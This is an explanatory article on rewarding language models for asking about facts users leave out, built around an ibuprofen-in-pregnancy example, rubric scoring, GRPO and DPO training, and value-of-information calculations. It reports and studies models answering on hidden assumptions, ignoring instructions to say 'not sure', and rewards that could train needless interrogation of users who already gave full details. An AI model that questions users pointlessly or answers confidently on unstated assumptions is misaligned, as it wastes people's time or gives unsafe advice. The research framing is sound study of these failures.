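# Rewarding language models for asking about circumstances the user has not given

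## What is a missing circumstance, and what can an assistant do about it?

Assistants built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often have no information about the user beyond the question. The right answer to many questions depends on something the user left out, such as their age, the medicines they take, the country they live in or what they want the answer for. Developers test and train these models partly by scoring their replies, and some scoring schemes give credit to a reply that asks for the missing fact or explains how the advice changes with it. The model keeps guessing if the credit is too small, but it may learn to ask about things that don't affect the answer if the credit is too large or goes to the wrong replies.

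### One question about ibuprofen

Suppose someone types, "Is it safe to take ibuprofen for my back pain?" Most adults can use the drug, according to the British National Health Service's guide *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*. A plain "yes" would therefore serve most people who ask, but the guide also lists people for whom ibuprofen may be unsuitable, including anyone who has had a stomach ulcer, has asthma or a heart, liver or kidney condition, or is pregnant.

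Taking ibuprofen would be bad advice for a woman who is 32 weeks pregnant. The US regulator, the FDA (2020), tells pregnant women not to use ibuprofen and related painkillers from 20 weeks onward unless a health professional advises it, because the drugs can cause rare but serious kidney problems in the unborn baby. From around 30 weeks, they can also harm the baby's heart. The NHS advises against ibuprofen throughout pregnancy unless a doctor or pharmacist recommends it.

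A missing circumstance is a fact about the user or their situation that the request leaves out and that could change the right answer. Pregnancy is a missing circumstance here. A request is underspecified if it has at least one missing circumstance, and clear if an assistant can answer it well as it stands.

The words "could change the right answer" matter because people leave out nearly everything about themselves. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) first defines a query as underspecified whenever it fails to establish the user's goal with certainty, which would cover almost any request. For real conversations, the paper instead uses three grades: critical (hard to answer well without the missing factor), minor (a good answer is possible anyway) and sufficient. Its classifier, a language model, graded more than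 23% of 600 English queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations as critical, including one from a person asking why a friend barely talks to them anymore.

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their questions. For two weeks they logged three junior researchers' use of a "deep research agent", a system that searches the literature and writes a long report, and compared the first and last wording of questions the researchers had reformulated. In 176 of 203 cases, the last version added information. The first version lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population, in 45% of those cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The sample was small, but the team also removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions. Removing the scope or the terminology made the answers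 substantially worse, while removing the preferences usually had little effect. Missing facts therefore differ in their value of information, which is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns the fact before it answers.

### Four ways to reply

An assistant that receives the ibuprofen question has four options.

| Option | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Ask a clarifying question | "Are you pregnant, and have you ever had a stomach ulcer, asthma, or heart, liver or kidney trouble? My answer depends on that." |
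| Give a conditional answer | "For most adults, yes: one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day. If you are pregnant, avoid it unless a doctor or pharmacist has told you to take it. Paracetamol is usually the better choice. If you have had an ulcer or asthma, or have a heart, liver or kidney condition, check with a pharmacist first." |
| Answer on a stated assumption | "I'm assuming you are a healthy adult and not pregnant. In that case yes, one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day." |
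| Answer on an unstated assumption | "Yes. Take one or two 200 mg tablets with food, up to three times a day." |

The last two replies give the same advice, but only the one that states its assumption lets a pregnant reader see that the advice is not meant for her. She still has to find out what she should take. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, describe this as the problem with any single best guess at an ambiguous query, because it forces hidden assumptions about what the user wants, and the error can carry over into what the user decides next.

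Researchers classify the options in slightly different ways. Herlihy and colleagues separate "clarify" (at most three questions) from "interrogate" (more than three), reasoning that no sensible user would sit through an unlimited list. They also count refusal as a response type. They call a conditional answer a "hedge", which can be confusing because people also use that word for any expression of doubt. "Ibuprofen isn't suitable for everyone, so consult a doctor" is a hedge in the loose sense, but it is not a conditional answer because it names no condition that would let the reader tell whether ibuprofen is suitable for her.

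Wen and colleagues sorted the replies of three research agents into Ask, Assume (the agent states its assumption and proceeds) and Unaware (the agent proceeds with no sign of having noticed a gap). Unaware was the most frequent category for every agent. In three of four conditions, Assume replies lost more quality than Unaware ones. The team suggests that agents tend to notice a gap when it is large, and a large gap hurts the answer whatever the agent writes about it, so the result doesn't show that stating an assumption does damage.

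An assistant can also combine these options. In *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which a model answers from retrieved documents, the target reply to a vague question always ends by asking the user a question, but what comes before it depends on how many readings are possible. With two or three readings, the reply gives a short answer for each. With four to eight, it lists the readings without answering them, and with very many it only asks the question.

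### Ambiguous words, false premises and things nobody knows

The question "Can I take Nurofen?" is ambiguous if the user loosely calls both Nurofen and Nurofen Plus "Nurofen". Nurofen is a brand name for ibuprofen, but Nurofen Plus, as the NHS's *Pregnancy, breastfeeding and fertility while taking ibuprofen and codeine* explains, also contains codeine, an opioid. The user knows which product they have, but an assistant can't tell from the word alone. The pregnant woman's question has no ambiguous words, but it leaves out a fact about her.

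Published taxonomies make roughly this distinction. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, separates semantic ambiguity, where a request has several valid readings that each lead to a complete answer, from underspecification, where the task can't be completed without the missing information. *CLAMBER* (2024), a benchmark of ambiguous queries, distinguishes terms with several meanings from queries that lack context, such as "When did he land on the moon?" A clarifying question can resolve either problem. But while users can quickly clarify an ambiguous word, they may not have known that a circumstance they left out mattered, which is a large part of why the assistant has to bring it up.

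When a question contains a false premise rather than a missing circumstance, the assistant should correct the premise. Suppose a user asks, "Since ibuprofen is the recommended painkiller in late pregnancy, how many tablets can I take?" She has already given the decisive fact, that she is in late pregnancy, but she has a wrong belief about ibuprofen. Asking how many weeks pregnant she is would not correct it. AskBench, the benchmark introduced in *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026), covers both cases. Half of it consists of ordinary exam-style questions with facts that determine the answer deleted or blurred. The other half keeps the facts but adds confidently worded false claims, which the model has to identify and correct before it answers.

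Some uncertainty would remain whatever the user replied. The FDA writes that it "cannot determine how likely" pregnant women are to have these side effects, since people respond differently depending on their health, their genes and the other medicines they take. A user can say how far along she is, but nobody has measured her own risk, and an honest assistant would tell her that.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists five causes of uncertainty: limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intent, questions with no definite answer, and predictions about the future. An assistant may be able to fix outdated information by searching the web and unclear intent by asking the user. A pregnancy the user hasn't mentioned doesn't fit neatly into any of the five. It comes closest to what OpenAI calls a "lack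 of sufficient information", but that entry also covers facts the model could look up, and the model can't find out by searching whether the user is pregnant.

### Criteria, rubrics and graders

To reward a model for handling such requests well, each reply needs a score. A criterion is one gradable statement about a reply, for example "asks whether the user is pregnant, or explains how the advice changes if she is". A rubric is the list of criteria for one request. The grader, a person or more often another language model, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, uses rubrics of this kind, written by physicians.

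Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual way of turning the grader's decisions into a single reward:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the reply, $c_k$ is one of the $K$ criteria, $s$ is the grader's score for that criterion (often 1 if met, 0 if not), and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight.

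Under an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question, a reply earns 5 points if it asks about pregnancy or makes the advice conditional on it, 3 points if it does the same for ulcers and for heart, liver and kidney disease, and 2 points if it gives a correct dose. The conditional answer in the table earns all 10. The clarifying question earns 8, because it contains no dose. The unstated assumption earns 2. The score for the stated assumption depends on the grader, because the reply mentions pregnancy without explaining how it would change the advice. A strict grader awards 2 points, and a lenient one could award 7.

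### From a score to a trained model

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, receives a reward for each, and is adjusted slightly to make highly rewarded replies more likely. This doesn't require anyone to write an ideal reply. Shan and Shao note that training typically also penalizes the model for drifting too far from a fixed reference copy of itself.

A reward of 8 means little until one knows what else the model might have written. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, handles this by sampling several replies to the same request and comparing them with one another. An older method, PPO, relies on a separately trained "critic" model to estimate how good a reply to expect, and GRPO does without it. In the notation of *Range-GRPO* (2026), reply number $i$ with reward $r_i$ has the advantage

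$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. Training then makes every token (word or piece of a word) in a reply more likely if the reply's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, with a limit on how much one update can change.

Suppose the group is the four sample replies and the grader is strict, so the rewards are 8, 10, 2 and 2. The average is 5.5 and the standard deviation is about 3.57. The conditional answer has an advantage of about +1.26, the clarifying question +0.70, and the two answers based on assumptions −0.98 each. Training on this group would push the model most strongly towards conditional answers and less strongly towards clarifying questions. The conditional answer scores higher than the question only because of the 2 points for the dose, which a question can't earn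 in its first turn.

Because replies are compared within a group, the model learns nothing when they all receive the same reward, since every advantage is then zero, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out. A model that has never been inclined to ask may well produce four confident answers that score 2 points each. The 8 points available for noticing the gap then have no effect, because no reply in the group has earned any of them.

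### Why credit for asking needs a condition

A user might instead ask, "I'm a healthy 30-year-old man with no allergies and I take no other medicine. How many 200 mg ibuprofen tablets can I take in a day?" The NHS limit is six in 24 hours, and the reply needs little more than that. If the invented rubric applied here unchanged, that answer would earn 2 points and questions about pregnancy and ulcers would earn 8, so GRPO would train the model to question a man who has already told it everything relevant.

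A criterion for asking should therefore give credit when the request is underspecified and none when it is clear. The simplest way to do this is to write a separate rubric for each request and include the criterion only where something is missing. A needless question on a clear request then doesn't change the score, so long as the rest of the reply contains the answer. To penalize it, the rubric needs a criterion with a negative weight. Alternatively, one general criterion can state the condition ("if the request omits a fact that would change the advice, the reply asks for it"). The grader must then judge for every request whether anything important is missing, and its mistakes directly affect the reward.

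For the same reason, an evaluation has to include both kinds of request. On IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents, Zhao and colleagues report how often a model asks at least one question on the vague tasks and how often it answers directly on the clear ones. A model that always asks would score 100% on the vague tasks and zero on the clear ones.

All of this assumes that someone can tell the two kinds of request apart. AskBench deletes facts from complete questions, so the researchers know exactly what is missing, but the missing facts may not matter. In one example, a 65-year-old man with diabetes and hypertension has acute chest pain, and the altered version mentions only "a patient" with chest pain and an ECG (a recording of the heart's electrical activity). The rubric lists his age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the details of the ECG. Nobody can interpret an ECG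 without its findings, but it is much less clear that a doctor who had them would also need the man's age to name the diagnosis. Zhao and colleagues still count a case as fully covered only if the model has obtained every item on the list.

*LHAW* uses a stricter test. It runs agents on the incomplete task and calls an omission "outcome-critical" only if the agents consistently fail. This works for tasks with a checkable end state. Advice about a painkiller has no such end state, so for health questions whoever writes the rubric has to judge which omissions matter.

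## Why do language models answer when they should ask?

The main explanation is the way people rate replies during training. A rater compares two replies to the ibuprofen question, a complete answer and "Are you pregnant?", and immediately picks the better one. The answer already looks useful, while the question would help only after the user had replied and the model had written its next message, which the rater never sees. A model trained on many thousands of such choices would learn to answer rather than ask.

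Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) give this explanation in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, though they only "speculate" that it is true. Some evidence supports it, but it can't be complete, because many models also fail to notice that anything is missing, and some do worse when they are free to ask.

### How rarely models ask

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 100 conversations each from collections of emotional support, English lessons and persuasion. Wherever the human expert had written a message, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write one from the same preceding conversation. They counted three things people do to make sure they understand each other: clarifying what the other person meant, asking a follow-up question to learn more, and acknowledging ("I see"). GPT-3.5's messages were on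 average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these than the human messages.

In this scheme, "Are you pregnant?" would be a follow-up, because it seeks a new fact rather than checking the meaning of something already said. In emotional support, people asked follow-ups in 27.9% of messages and the model in 10.8%, but in the English lessons the rates were close, at 12.0% for teachers and 11.6% for the model. Clarifications were rare for everyone. In emotional support, people sought clarification in 3.1% of messages and the model never did.

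Logs of real chats also show that models rarely ask for clarification. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled turns from two sets of conversations between people and OpenAI models. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that models are three times less likely to clarify. But in other conversations the team labelled, where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in only 2% of turns. The difference between people and models is much larger for follow-ups. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. The models tended to write more instead, and 45% of their turns went beyond what the user had reasonably asked for, against 5% for the human assistants. The tasks differed between the collections, so part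 of the difference between models and human assistants may come from what people wanted help with.

### What preference training does

If raters prefer answers, preferred replies should contain fewer questions than rejected ones. In 2023, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues checked this in UltraFeedback, a public dataset of ranked replies. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. This fits the explanation, but the dataset is synthetic, so the count doesn't measure what human raters prefer. The count also includes every kind of question, even polite closing offers of more help.

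They then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely. As DPO training went on, the model's use of follow-ups, clarifications and acknowledgements agreed less and less with where human experts had used them (correlations between −0.70 and −0.89). The earlier training stage, in which the model imitates sample conversations, had no such effect. In Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real human feedback, they found that the three acts were 12.1% less frequent after DPO and 7.0% less frequent after PPO.

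Preference training seems to worsen the habit of answering without asking, but it is less clear that it creates the habit. Before any preference training, the Mistral model clarified in about 0.5% of its emotional-support messages, already far below the human rate of 3.1%. Afterwards it clarified in 0.9%, a difference well within the margin of error. The model may clarify so rarely partly because the assistant asked a question of any kind in only 11.8% of the conversations it had learned to imitate.

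### Labels from simulated later turns

To address this, Zhang, Knox and Choi propose collecting "double-turn" preferences, in which the rater answers the model's question and reads its next reply before saying which first response was better. In their experiments, they used simulated users, each with a particular answer in mind, instead of human raters.

The ibuprofen question shows how the labelling works. Suppose three people send it: a healthy adult, a pregnant woman and a man with a stomach ulcer. An immediate "yes" suits one of the three and scores 1/3. If the model asks "Are you pregnant?", the woman gets the right advice, the healthy adult still gets his "yes", and the man with the ulcer wrongly gets one too, for a score of 2/3. A question that covers pregnancy and ulcers scores 3/3. In general, a question $q$ put to $k$ users scores

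$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}_i, y_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the answer user $i$ needed, $\hat{y}_i$ is the answer the model gives after hearing that user's reply, and EM ("exact match") is 1 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. A pointless question, such as one about the user's favourite colour, leaves everyone with the same "yes" and scores 1/3. That ties with answering at once, and ties go to the direct answer. The rule gives the model a reason not to ask when asking changes nothing.

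The researchers tested this on short factual questions that people had typed into Google, many of which have several correct answers depending on how they are read. They used three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate example questions written by GPT-4, then trained it with DPO on labels of one kind or another. The scores below are F1 scores, which measure how well a model's final answers match those the different users expected (100 is perfect).

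| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, single-turn labels | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, double-turn labels | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, imitation only | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses, double-turn labels | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Among the models that always ask, double-turn labels, which count what happens later, beat single-turn labels by about four to six points. Double-turn training also made the models that could choose whether to ask do so more often. Llama 2 went from asking on 12% of questions to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%.

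Llama 2 was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to ask. After training it scored 24.3, while a version that asked equally often but at random would have scored 23.4. The trained model's choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices. Zhang and colleagues had a better result on a narrower test. When a question was clear and the model's own answer was correct, the model answered without asking 61.9% of the time, compared with 55.4% for random choices. It had learned something about when its own answer was good enough, but very little about when people would find a question ambiguous.

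The experiment supports the single-turn explanation only indirectly. The single-turn labels came from an existing reward model (a model trained to predict which reply raters prefer), which ranked clarifying questions against one another. It never compared a question with an answer, which is where the supposed bias lies. The double-turn labels not only looked further ahead but also used the known correct answers, which the reward model was not given. No human raters took part, so the experiment didn't test whether people reject a good question and then change their minds after seeing what it leads to.

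When Llama 2 always asked, its F1 on clear questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, although there was supposedly nothing to clarify. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that questions can help a model recover the right answer generally. But the simulated user had access to the expected answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained it word for word, but other replies could still hint strongly at it.

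### When the missing facts arrive late

Asking is worthwhile only if the model can use the reply. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) found that models were bad at using facts that came in later messages. The researchers cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and only later says how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt.

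Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. On average, they did 39% worse when the instruction arrived one piece at a time than when they got it all at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a bulleted list, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Consistency suffered most. A model's best runs on a given instruction got 16% worse, but the gap between its best and worst runs more than doubled.

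This experiment measures how much guessing early hurts performance, not whether models ask, because the simulated user volunteers the facts either way. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, offer a finished solution too soon, and then keep relying on it after new facts had contradicted it. In one variant, the user repeated every fact in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6, compared with 90.9 when it received the same facts in a single message at the start. The main difference was that the conversation still contained GPT-4o's earlier attempts.

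Extra reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before replying, did about as badly as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

Laban and Hayashi attribute most of the loss to unreliable models. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models are capable but misread the user's intent, and they report a method that significantly reduces the loss. Under either explanation, asking a question before the first attempt should help, because the model would then have no wrong solution of its own to rely on.

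This also affects double-turn labels, because a good question gets no credit if the model then fails to make good use of the reply. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by using one model to ask and a separate one to answer. When they used a single model for both, the F1 score fell from 32.8 to 28.7 on Llama 2 and by about two points on the other models.

### Failing to notice, and asking badly

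A model that never asks may have failed to detect that information is missing, or it may have detected this but been unable to identify what information it needs. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tested these two abilities separately on models available between June 2024 and March 2025. Each problem lacks exactly one fact, so there is an objectively right question to ask.

To test whether models notice missing information, the researchers mixed complete and incomplete problems and told the models to reply "not sure" when they couldn't determine the answer. In the planning problems, which involve rearranging stacks of blocks, 41.8% of cases called for "not sure". GPT-4o gave that reply in 0.7% of cases, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in 1.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 4.6%. Despite the instruction, the models almost always committed to an answer.

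Li and colleagues tested whether models could ask the right question by having them pick one from a list. Several models picked correctly on more than 90% of school maths problems, but the best scores were 49.9% on logic puzzles, from o1-preview, and 47.3% on planning problems, from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. GPT-4o chose the right question for 27.4% of the logic puzzles, and its score was the same when the researchers kept only the puzzles it could solve with all the facts present, so the difficulty of the puzzles alone does not explain its low score.

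Noticing that something was missing was only weakly correlated with identifying what it was, with correlations from 0.09 to 0.29 across models and problems. Rewarding a model based only on whether it asked would therefore do little to teach it what to ask.

Some models answer without asking even when they can tell that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie gave ten models 1,000 factual questions. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions when they were simply asked to answer. Models asked even less when given relevant Wikipedia passages, as if the passages settled what the user meant. The paper came out in May 2026 but tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

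Su and Cardie think rewards explain this, because models learn not to express doubts when doing so earns no reward. That agrees with the single-turn explanation, though they didn't train any models to test it. The models may also have "known" less than the paper's title suggests. Most of them wrongly called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their success on the ambiguous ones came from a general tendency to answer "ambiguous".

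Language models often fail to ask questions even when told that they may. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this with medical exam questions. The model starts with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a second language model plays the patient and answers from the full record. Without an explicit option to ask, the models never asked anything. The researchers then told Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to choose at each turn between asking and answering. In most cases the models still asked nothing, and their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% compared with answering straight away from the same few facts.

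GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 45.6% to 42.2% when it asked questions. The missing facts mattered, since it scored 55.8% when it had the full record from the start. But it wasted many of its questions by repeating itself or asking for things the record didn't contain. Its questions did produce useful information, which it struggled to use in the form of a dialogue. Removing the repeated questions and rewriting the conversation as an ordinary paragraph raised accuracy by 5.7 points, to more than two points above the version that never asked.

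GPT-3.5 did better with a more careful procedure, reaching 50.2%. The model explained what information it had and what was missing, rated its confidence on a five-point scale, did this three times, and asked a question if its average confidence was too low. The explanation helped because the model could use the description of what was missing when it wrote the question. It did little to improve the decision about when to ask.

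Prompting the model to ask questions also worked poorly in *Grounding Gaps*. In emotional support conversations, the prompt raised GPT-3.5's rate of follow-up questions from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%. Clarifications rose from zero to 1.2%, but their placement matched where human supporters asked for clarification no better than chance.

### Agents in 2026

Some newer models do ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three AI agents on office tasks in a simulated company. The tasks were missing necessary information, and the agents had a tool for asking the user. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The first question often came late, on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. The large differences in how often the models asked suggest that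 how a developer trains its models matters a great deal, but we can't tell from the figures which part of the training is responsible.

*LHAW* (2026) used a language model to label faults in agents' questions. Among trials in which the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked more than it needed to in 38%, and the Gemini models asked too little in 31%. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one. Across all models, agents asked too little in 26% of trials with questions, and in 48% of those where the agent went on to fail the task.

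*AM-Bench* (October 2026) gives examples from more recent models. On an incomplete task about filtering bank transactions, an agent running GPT-Sol asked which company it should look for, where to save the result and what format to use. The agent could hardly have finished without knowing the company, but a chatbot can write a fluent reply about ibuprofen without knowing that the user is pregnant. Models may therefore ask less often in health conversations than these agents did.

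## When is a question worth what it costs the user?

Answering "Are you pregnant?" takes a few seconds, but it delays the advice, and some users would rather not tell a chatbot. The question is worth asking if its value of information outweighs these drawbacks. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a formula for working that out.

### The formula

The value of a question is the expected outcome of the best action after the user's reply, minus the expected outcome of the best action now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to language models. In slightly different notation, their formula is

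$$\mathrm{VoI}(q)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid q)\,\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}b_z(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)\;-\;\max_{a}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

Here $\theta$ is the missing circumstance (pregnant or not pregnant, say), and $b(\theta)$ is the probability the assistant gives to each possibility before asking. An action $a$ is a piece of advice, and its utility $U(\theta,a)$ measures how well it serves a user in circumstance $\theta$. The last sum is the expected utility of one piece of advice, and "max" selects the advice with the highest expected utility. In the first half of the formula, $q$ is the question, $z$ is a reply the user might give, $p(z\mid q)$ is the probability of that reply, and $b_z(\theta)$ is the assistant's updated probability for each possibility after hearing it.

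Let $c$ be the burden on the user of answering a question, measured in the same units as $U$. The assistant should ask a question $q$ only if $\mathrm{VoI}(q)>c$. If several questions qualify, it asks the one with the largest $\mathrm{VoI}(q)-c$, recalculates after the reply, and gives its advice once no remaining question meets the condition.

Suppose a drug is unsafe for 5% of the people who ask about it. Correct advice is worth 1, a wrong "no" is worth 0, and a wrong "yes" is worth −20 because it could injure someone. (All these numbers are invented.) If the assistant doesn't ask, the two possible answers are worth

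$$\text{"yes"}: 0.95\times 1+0.05\times(-20)=-0.05 \qquad \text{"no"}: 0.95\times 0+0.05\times 1=0.05$$

If the assistant doesn't ask, its best answer is "no", even though the drug is safe for 19 users in 20. That answer is worth 0.05. If the assistant asks and every user replies truthfully, everyone gets correct advice, which is worth 1. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

If the drug is unsafe for only 0.1% of users, saying "yes" without asking is worth 0.999 − 0.02 = 0.979, and the question adds 0.021. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the assistant should ask in the first case and say "yes" in the second. The example leaves out conditional answers, a third option that could make asking less valuable in both cases.

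### Rare dangers and useless questions

A rare circumstance can still justify a question if the error is serious enough. Suppose the risk stays at 0.1%, but a wrong "yes" is worth −1,000, as it might be for a drug that can kill. A blind "yes" is then worth −0.001 and a blind "no" 0.001, so the question is worth 0.999.

Greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily make a question more valuable either. Uncertainty is highest when a drug is unsafe for half of all users. With the original utilities, the question is then worth only 0.5, because a blind "no" is already right half the time and carries no penalty when wrong. If the drug is unsafe for 5% of users, uncertainty is much lower, but the question is worth almost twice as much.

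A question can reduce uncertainty and still have no value, because the answer wouldn't change the assistant's advice. Suppose the overall risk is 0.1%, but it is 0.3% for the 20% of users who are over 60 and 0.05% for everyone else. Asking about age would give the assistant a better estimate of the user's risk. But with these utilities, "yes" remains the best advice until the risk passes 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. The assistant would say "yes" to both groups, so the question has zero value and would only take up the user's time.

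*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that the value of a question, before subtracting its cost, is never negative. The proof assumes that the same actions are available before and after the reply, and that the assistant always chooses the best one given what it has learned. Language models often don't choose the best action. Suppose a model misuses the reply and gives one user in ten the wrong advice, whatever their circumstance. In the 0.1% case, asking then leads to an average outcome of about 0.898, worse than the 0.979 from answering "yes" without asking. In the MediQ experiments, GPT-3.5 was similarly less accurate when it asked questions than when it answered straight away.

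### From scheduling software to ranked questions

Decision theorists worked out the value of information in the 1960s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, was an early application of the idea to everyday software. It sets out twelve principles for programs that share work with their users. One is that a program unsure of the user's intentions should ask, while "considering the costs of potentially bothering a user needlessly".

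His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program. It estimated from the text of an open email how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and opened the calendar with its best guess at an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one utility for users who want the service and another for users who don't. He left the numbers open, but they might look like this:

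| Option | User wants the service | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1 | 0 |

Asking is less annoying than an unwanted appointment but slower than creating a wanted one, so it makes sense at intermediate probabilities. With these invented utilities, LookOut should do nothing if the probability that the user wants the service is below 37.5%, ask between 37.5% and about 78%, and act above that. These thresholds depend on the utilities. For example, an unwanted appointment is more disruptive if the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be more confident before it acts. For the same reason, a fixed rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 80% sure" can't suit both decisions about a calendar and decisions about a drug.

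In Horvitz's scheme, someone has to specify the utility of asking. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) shows how to calculate it for a robot that can ask about an instruction before acting on it. The total cost of asking is the cost of the question plus the expected cost of the robot's decision after the reply. Choosing the option with the lowest cost then amounts to comparing the value of information with the cost of the question.

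*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) uses expected value to choose among questions. In its example, someone on a help site for the Ubuntu operating system wants to configure some settings but leaves out details of their computer. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question because the person can probably answer it and the answer is likely to help. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they run a particular version on a particular type of machine is too specific, since an answer of "No" or "I do not know" would add little information.

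To score a question, Rao and Daumé multiply the probability of each possible answer by how much more complete the post would be with that answer, then add up the results. They don't subtract the value of acting now, but this doesn't affect the ranking because that value is the same for every question. They also don't subtract anything for the user's effort in answering. Their score can therefore be used to pick the best question from a list, but not to decide whether any of them is worth asking.

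They collected 77,097 posts from three technical help sites, each paired with a question a reader had asked and the post author's answer, and trained a small neural network on 80% of them. They then tested it on 500 of the held-back posts. Each came with ten candidate questions that two experts had judged. In 27.7% of cases, the network's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a similar network without the expected-value calculation and 17.5% for random choice. When the researchers removed the reader's original question from each list, the neural networks' results no longer differed significantly from each other.

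The experts seldom agreed on which question was best. Their agreement was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 on whether a question was acceptable. For about 85% of posts, both experts accepted the same three or more questions. A reward that gives credit for only one question would therefore penalize models for asking other good ones.

### Does the calculation help language models?

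Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in the formula and simulate the user's likely replies. One of their tests mixes two guessing games, in which the agent must identify either an animal from a list of 100, for a reward of 1, or a patient's disease from a list of 15, for a reward of 10. The researchers compared the formula with simpler strategies, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold. They tried nine settings of these strategies and kept the best one for each question cost, which gave the alternatives an advantage. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rewards after subtracting the cost of questions were as follows.

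| Cost per question | Value of information | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (confidence threshold) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

The formula won when the penalty for asking was low and lost when it was high. In the last row, an agent with accurate estimates would have asked nothing and scored about zero. This one kept asking questions that weren't worth the penalty, probably because it overestimated how much the replies would help. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals, and mistakes about diseases do more harm.

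Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared choosing questions by how much they improve the answer with choosing them by how much they reduce uncertainty. They used ambiguous factual questions, simulated users, and a language model that graded the final answers from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, choosing by improvement scored 0.537 with about two questions per query and 0.553 with between five and six. Choosing by uncertainty took up to nine questions and never scored above 0.54. The differences in score are small, so the main benefit of choosing by improvement was that users answered fewer questions. Even with that method, the three or four questions after the first two added less than 0.02.

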